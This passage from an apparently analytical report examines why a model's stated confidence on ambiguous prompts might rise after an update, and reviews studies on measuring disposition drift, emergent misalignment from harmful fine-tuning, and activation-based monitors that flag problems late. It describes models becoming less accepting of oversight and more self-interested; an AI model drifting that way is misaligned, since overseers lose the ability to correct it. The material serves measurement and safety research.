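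The collapse did not occur in every model. On four other sets of questions, the AUROC of CCPS after reinforcement learning was between 0.42 and 0.49 for Qwen2.5 3B, but between 0.63 and 0.71 for Llama 3.2 3B and the larger Qwen2.5 7B. Despite its improvement, P(Sufficient) gave badly wrong probabilities for the trained Qwen2.5 3B, with an ECE between 0.33 and 0.64 on the same four sets. It ranked the answers better than most other methods did, but the average of its probabilities would be useless for estimating accuracy.

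Agreement between samples kept its predictive value much better through the training. The researchers stopped each model just before its final answer and sampled five short answers. A score based on how well the answers agreed had an AUROC of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 on all four sets, both before and after reinforcement learning. Using this score to adjust an estimator to the trained model, without new labels, raised the average AUROC from 0.704 to 0.721. That gain is small, and the estimator already used sample agreement before the adjustment.

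These were factual questions with accepted answers. A reward for correct answers can make a model drop the less common of two readings. After training, sample agreement could therefore remain a good sign of missing knowledge but become a worse sign that the prompt is missing a detail.

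## What a rise in confidence on unclear prompts would indicate

Suppose a company keeps a fixed set of 200 unclear prompts, taken from real conversations in which the user later explained what they meant. It runs its model on these prompts before and after every update and asks the model how sure it is of each answer. After one update, the average stated confidence rises from 0.62 to 0.81. All figures about this company are invented.

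The prompts are the same both times, so the rise can't come from a change in what users ask. It still has at least six possible explanations, some harmless and some not. Five other measurements help to tell them apart:

- accuracy against the intended reading, meaning the share of answers that fit what the user meant
- the variety of readings in ten sampled answers to each prompt
- how often the model asks for clarification
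- stated confidence on matched clear prompts, which are the same 200 prompts with the missing detail restored
- whether token-level confidence moves together with stated confidence

Measuring the clarification rate requires a run in which the model can ask clarifying questions. The other measurements are easier to interpret if the model has to answer every prompt, because otherwise a change in which prompts it answers would affect all of those measurements.

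### Better guesses or fewer readings

A rise in confidence may mean that the model has become better at working out what users mean. Unclear prompts often contain clues. In *Wrong with Confidence*, some of the shortened questions still narrowed the answer down a lot, although one about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?", which contains almost no clue to the answer. The five models asked for clarification about equally often, but when they did answer, removing the detail affected their error rates very differently. Gemma 3 27B's rose from 41.7% to 60.0%, while Nemotron 3 Super's rose only from 40.7% to 43.5%. If an update improved one model's handling of unclear prompts by a similar amount, its accuracy would rise along with its confidence, and the higher confidence would be justified.

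The model may instead have stopped considering other readings. Rewarding only correct answers pushes a model toward this, as the 51/49 example showed. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning, describes a run in which entropy fell and the model put more and more probability on its "first-guess answers". The model's attempts at each problem became so similar that they earned similar rewards, and learning stalled.

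*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found that further training reduced variety in the meaning of answers, not in their wording. The loss was largest on easy tasks with one dominant way of solving them. A prompt with one popular reading seems similar, although the study did not test ambiguous prompts. Reinforcement learning increased variety on most tasks in one line of models but reduced it further in another line trained with the same method. The company therefore can't infer the cause of the rise in confidence from the type of training it used.

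Under both explanations, confidence rises and the samples agree more. The explanations differ in whether the samples agree on what the user meant, so the company needs the accuracy figure to tell them apart. It could also count how often the model states the reading it has assumed, since a model that writes "assuming you mean the 2017 film" still has information about the other films. Such remarks are rare, however. In *Wrong with Confidence*, only 27 of the 471 answers to unclear prompts stated an assumption or noted that something was missing.

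### A new way of reporting, or a lower threshold

Training can change the confidence numbers a model reports without changing its answers. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) trained GPT-4.1 mini to report target confidence values. Adding random noise of up to 0.05 to the targets made the model use a larger set of numbers, so its choice of numbers depends partly on the training examples. An update that taught a model to write "80%" where it used to write "60%" would produce a rise much like the company's. The readings and token-level confidence would not change, and stated confidence would probably rise on clear prompts too.

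A model's confidence ratings can vary without tracking its reliability. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) recorded models' confidence when they faced misleading information. Claude gave the top rating least often, on about 55% of items, but its ratings barely correlated with whether it followed the misleading information. They varied mainly with how the instructions were framed. Gemini gave the top rating 91% of the time, but its few lower ratings predicted its decisions to some extent.

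The threshold for answering may also have fallen, which in the two-stage account of Kumaran and colleagues would mean fewer requests for clarification. The threshold can move while confidence stays fixed. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), a model made a choice and then received contrary advice. It kept its choice more often than not if its initial confidence was above 0.77 when the adviser was 50% accurate, and above 0.96 when the adviser was 70% accurate.

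The effect of a lower threshold for answering on the company's average confidence depends on how the company counts requests for clarification. If it leaves them out, the average should fall, because the extra answers have confidence below the old threshold. If it counts them as zero confidence, the average can rise a lot. For example, if the average confidence of the answers stays at 0.90, answering 180 of the 200 prompts instead of 138 raises the overall average from 0.62 to 0.81. This effect disappears when the model has to answer every prompt, although stated confidence may still rise if it partly reflects readiness to commit to an answer.

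Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, argue that a model can also learn to write "I may be wrong" without raising its threshold for asserting things. They offer no experiment on this, but *Wrong with Confidence* has relevant data on unprompted hedging. Its results imply that models hedged about 14% of their answers to clear prompts and 22% of those to unclear ones. Among wrong answers, the difference was smaller (22.3% for clear prompts and 27.3% for unclear ones) and was not statistically significant.

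### A changed test, or prompts the model has seen

The rise may come from a change in the test. The same answers can get very different token-level confidence depending on the text placed before them. Stated confidence also depends on how the answer is presented. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found more confidence in answers presented as the model's own reply than in answers presented in the user's message. A company that rewrote its testing software between the two runs could therefore raise the average by moving the answer from the user's message to the model's reply.

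Errors in processing the replies can be just as large. The two raters in *Wrong with Confidence* agreed well with each other because both had labelled many requests for clarification as wrong answers. An audit later changed 247 labels, 238 of them on unclear prompts. Those 238 are all the clarification requests and refusals in the final count, apart from one reply that was cut off. Before the audit, the data would have shown that the models almost never asked for clarification and had an error rate of up to 68% on unclear prompts, instead of 52%. The best safeguard is to rerun the old version of the model with the new software. If its average confidence also comes out near 0.81, the model update did not cause the rise.

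Finally, the model may have trained on the 200 prompts. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, trained a model with reinforcement learning on some test problems and held others back. Entropy fell on both sets, though more on the problems the model had seen, so low entropy alone was not enough to identify them. A better test was to show the model its first solution and ask for a different one. On problems it had trained on, the entropy pattern of the second solution tended to repeat that of the first.

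If the training data included the intended readings, accuracy on the 200 prompts would rise too, and the result would look just like better guessing. Testing the model on new prompts can reveal this but can't rule it out. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, trained reasoning models on half of a test's questions and found that the models also became more confident on the unseen half. If average confidence on new prompts is still around 0.62, the model has probably seen the old ones. If it is 0.81 on both sets, the model may still have seen the old ones, and accuracy on the new prompts matters more.

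### What else should move

The table lists the changes to expect under each explanation. Except for requests for clarification, the entries apply to a model that has to answer every prompt.

| Explanation | Accuracy against intended reading | Variety of readings | Requests for clarification | Confidence on clear prompts | Stated and token-level confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses the reading better | Rises with confidence | Falls, towards what users meant | May fall, mainly where the guess is right | Little change | Both rise |
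| Stopped considering other readings | Little change | Falls, towards the most common reading | Falls, even where the guess is wrong | Little change | Both rise |
| Reports confidence differently | No change | No change | No change | Probably rises | Only stated confidence rises |
| Lower threshold for answering | No change | No change | Falls | Little change | Token-level stays the same; stated may rise |
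| Changed test | Any change also appears when the old model is retested | Same | Same | Same | May move apart |
| Has seen the prompts | Rises on old prompts, less or not at all on new ones | Falls, mostly on old prompts | May fall on old prompts | Rises if it has seen those too | Both rise, usually more on old prompts |

Most of these patterns are inferences from how the measurements work. An update can also do several of these things at once, and the patterns would then overlap.

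The nearest experimental support comes from *Confident in a Confidence Score*, which compared the same test items before and after fine-tuning. In one example, a model asked whether lightning ever strikes twice in the same place gave the right answer with a confidence score of 0.39. After fine-tuning, it gave the wrong answer with a score of 0.70. Between an early and a late stage of training, cases where token-level confidence rose while quality fell outnumbered the reverse in 13 of 18 combinations of model and task. For Llama 3.1 8B on a reading task, such cases made up 51% of all items, against 12% for the reverse. A score based on agreement between samples more often erred towards too little confidence. Ordinary fine-tuning can therefore make two confidence measures diverge, even on unambiguous prompts.

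### Two outcomes with the same rise

Suppose the company has retested the old model, tried new prompts and found no sign of a changed test or of training on the old prompts. The table shows two results it might then get from the remaining measurements.

| Measurement | Before the update | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Token-level confidence | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
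| Accuracy against intended reading | 50% | 70% | 51% |
| Average number of readings in ten samples | 2.4 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Prompts on which the model asks for clarification | 30% | 20% | 8% |
| Stated confidence on matched clear prompts | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

In both outcomes, token-level confidence rises with stated confidence, and confidence on clear prompts hardly changes. This makes a new reporting style a less likely explanation. A lower threshold for answering would not by itself raise token-level confidence either, though it may have contributed to the fall in requests for clarification.

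In outcome A, accuracy rises by 20 points and confidence by 19. The model was overconfident by 12 points before the update and by 11 points after it. Users get more of the answers they wanted, and the stated confidence is about as trustworthy as before.

In outcome B, overconfidence grows from 12 points to 30. Nearly all the samples now follow one reading, but that reading is wrong about as often as before. The model also produces far fewer clarifying questions, so more of its mistakes reach users without a warning. The company could test whether the model can still handle the other readings by giving it clarified versions of each prompt, as in clarification ensembling. If it answers those correctly, it can still use the other readings but no longer does so on the original prompts, and an instruction to check for ambiguity might help.

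The variety of readings falls in both outcomes, so sample agreement could not have told them apart. Without the users' explanations of what they meant, the company would have had little evidence about which one had occurred.

### Measuring a change in disposition

A company may also worry that the rise is part of a wider change in how the model behaves. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, October 2026) presents a method for detecting changes in a model's dispositions, which are stable tendencies such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting being shut down. The method deals with the same problem of comparing two versions of a model on fixed prompts, though it does not measure confidence.

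Kaplan wrote 30 questions about self-interest, such as whether a model would turn down computing resources it doesn't need for its task, and 30 about accepting human oversight. Each question has six paraphrases. Another 35 prompts are harmful requests. A separate language model labels each reply as aligned or not, and the *drift* is the change in the share of aligned replies. The uncertainty calculation resamples whole questions because paraphrases of the same question are not independent evidence.

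To check the method against known changes, Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. The baseline was a model fine-tuned only on correct answers, which separates the effect of the harmful content from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

Each version also answered everything twice. The true difference between two runs of the same version is zero, so any measured difference is noise. On self-interest, the 95% interval wrongly excluded zero in 2 of 40 such comparisons, the number expected by chance.

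Kaplan uses the noise to calculate the smallest drift the test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. For self-interest, this smallest detectable drift ranged from about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on to about 11 points for Llama. Halving it requires four times as many questions.

When a comparison shows no clear change, Kaplan reports how large a change could have gone undetected. This bound is the smallest range around zero that contains the whole 90% interval.

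| Comparison on self-interest | Measured drift | 90% interval | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on, 75% harmful | −1.2 | −2.9 to +0.9 | ±2.9 |
| Qwen, reasoning off, 25% harmful | −4.7 | −9.2 to +0.3 | ±9.2 |
| Llama, correct advice against the original model | −2.2 | −8.6 to +4.2 | ±8.6 |

The top row is good evidence of little or no drift, while the others do not rule out substantial drift. But even a tight bound applies only to the settings tested. When Kaplan switched off Qwen's reasoning, the same model trained on 75% harmful answers was 30.4 points less aligned than the baseline. A company that measures confidence only with reasoning on could similarly miss a change, though nobody has shown this for confidence.

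The same calculation is useful for outcome B. If the company scores one answer per prompt and treats the two versions' answers as independent, the standard error of the change in accuracy is

√(0.50 × 0.50/200 + 0.51 × 0.49/200) ≈ 0.05

The measured gain of one point therefore has a 90% interval from about −7 to +9 points. True accuracy may have improved by as much as nine points, but that would account for less than half of the 19-point rise in confidence. The test would detect a true 14-point change in accuracy 80% of the time, so 200 prompts are enough to tell outcome A from outcome B but not to detect a small improvement.

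### What one average can hide

Before the main experiments, Kaplan ran a smaller test of seven dispositions on Qwen. Training on harmful advice lowered the overall score by 2.6 points, with an interval from −8.2 to +2.4, so there was no clear change overall. But self-interest worsened by about 18 points and acceptance of oversight by about 16. Kaplan concludes that a single overall score would have missed the drift.

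That is true of this test, but the test was small, with 47 questions. If two of seven dispositions fall by 18 and 16 points and the rest stay the same, an equally weighted average falls by about 5 points, which a larger test could detect. Kaplan also picked out the two dispositions after seeing the results. With new questions, self-interest still fell by 12 points, but acceptance of oversight fell by only about 3, which was no longer a clear drop. Averaging made the change smaller without removing it, but even a precise overall score would not have shown which disposition had changed.

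Two other studies support this last point. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in which behaviours had increased. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) summarised the internal changes in each fine-tuned model with a single number. Two versions of Llama had almost the same number, but one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%.

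Average confidence has the same weakness. Suppose half of the company's prompts lack a detail and the other half are clear but have several valid answers. Confidence might rise from 0.58 to 0.96 on the prompts with a missing detail and stay at 0.66 on the others. The average would then rise from 0.62 to 0.81, which is only half the increase on the prompts where overconfidence does the most harm.

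The average could also stay at 0.62 while confidence rises by 0.2 on one half of the prompts and falls by 0.2 on the other. That could happen to token-level confidence if a model stops considering other readings but learns a greater number of valid answers. An unchanged average is therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin propose replacing single scores with a profile for each version of a model. For confidence, that would mean at least a separate average for each kind of ambiguity.

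### Whether a rise predicts later behaviour

No study appears to have directly tested whether rising confidence on ambiguous prompts predicts a later change in a model's behaviour. Experiments support some steps in that argument, but most used other kinds of prompt.

| Link | Support |
|---|---|
| Further training can raise confidence with little or no gain in accuracy | Experiments, mostly on questions with accepted answers |
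| Changing a model's confidence changes whether it answers or holds back | Experiments on factual questions |
| Harmful fine-tuning changes dispositions and an internal reading of confidence together | Experiments on small open models |
| A rise on unclear prompts means that the model has dropped other readings | Inference; other explanations fit |
| A rise on unclear prompts comes before a change in disposition | Untested |

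Within one model, confidence and behaviour are also less closely linked than they may seem. In Saxena and Upadhyay's tool-use experiments, the models that reacted most strongly to an added sentence were hardly any better at changing their behaviour on the right questions (correlation 0.13).

The method for reading confidence from a model's activations comes from Nghiem and colleagues. They gave a model instructions that either embody or contradict a trait, and took the difference in its activations as the direction for that trait. They did this for seven traits, including confidence. Kaplan used the same method on Qwen and found that the confidence reading rose steadily with the share of harmful training answers. The reading had made 35% of its full shift when 50% of the answers were harmful, and 58% when 75% were.

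This is the closest anyone has come to linking rising confidence with a worse disposition, but the evidence is weak. The reading measures how confident the model's manner is on 115 neutral prompts, and little of how sure it is of a particular answer. Harmless training also moves the readings. Fine-tuning on correct advice shifted Qwen's power-seeking reading, and the harmful content then added a further shift about half as large. Confidence was also not essential for detecting misalignment. A monitor that used only honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) made the same decisions on new training data as one that used all seven traits.

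Even the full monitor gave little advance warning. Nghiem and colleagues followed 24 training runs that ended with a misaligned model, checking every ten steps. In four runs, the monitor flagged a problem before the model's answers became misaligned. It did so at the same check in 16 runs and afterwards in the other four.

Alarms based on token entropy have a similar limit within a single response. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026), such an alarm separated failed responses from normal ones almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.98 or more. But it warned of only about 2% to 8% of the failures before they began.

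*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) links an early confidence signal, token entropy before reinforcement learning, to later success on problems with checkable answers. Models with lower entropy before reinforcement learning did worse after it, and the gap in entropy between two versions of a model grew from 4.3-fold to 12.3-fold during training. The study did not examine ambiguity or dispositions.

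To test directly whether a rise in confidence gives early warning of a change in disposition, researchers could save a model at many points during training on harmful data. At each point, they would measure several dispositions and the model's confidence on the same ambiguous prompts. They would also need matched runs on harmless data, since ordinary training can raise confidence too. The rise would count as an early warning only if it came before the change in disposition, and did so more often in the runs on harmful data than in the runs on harmless data.
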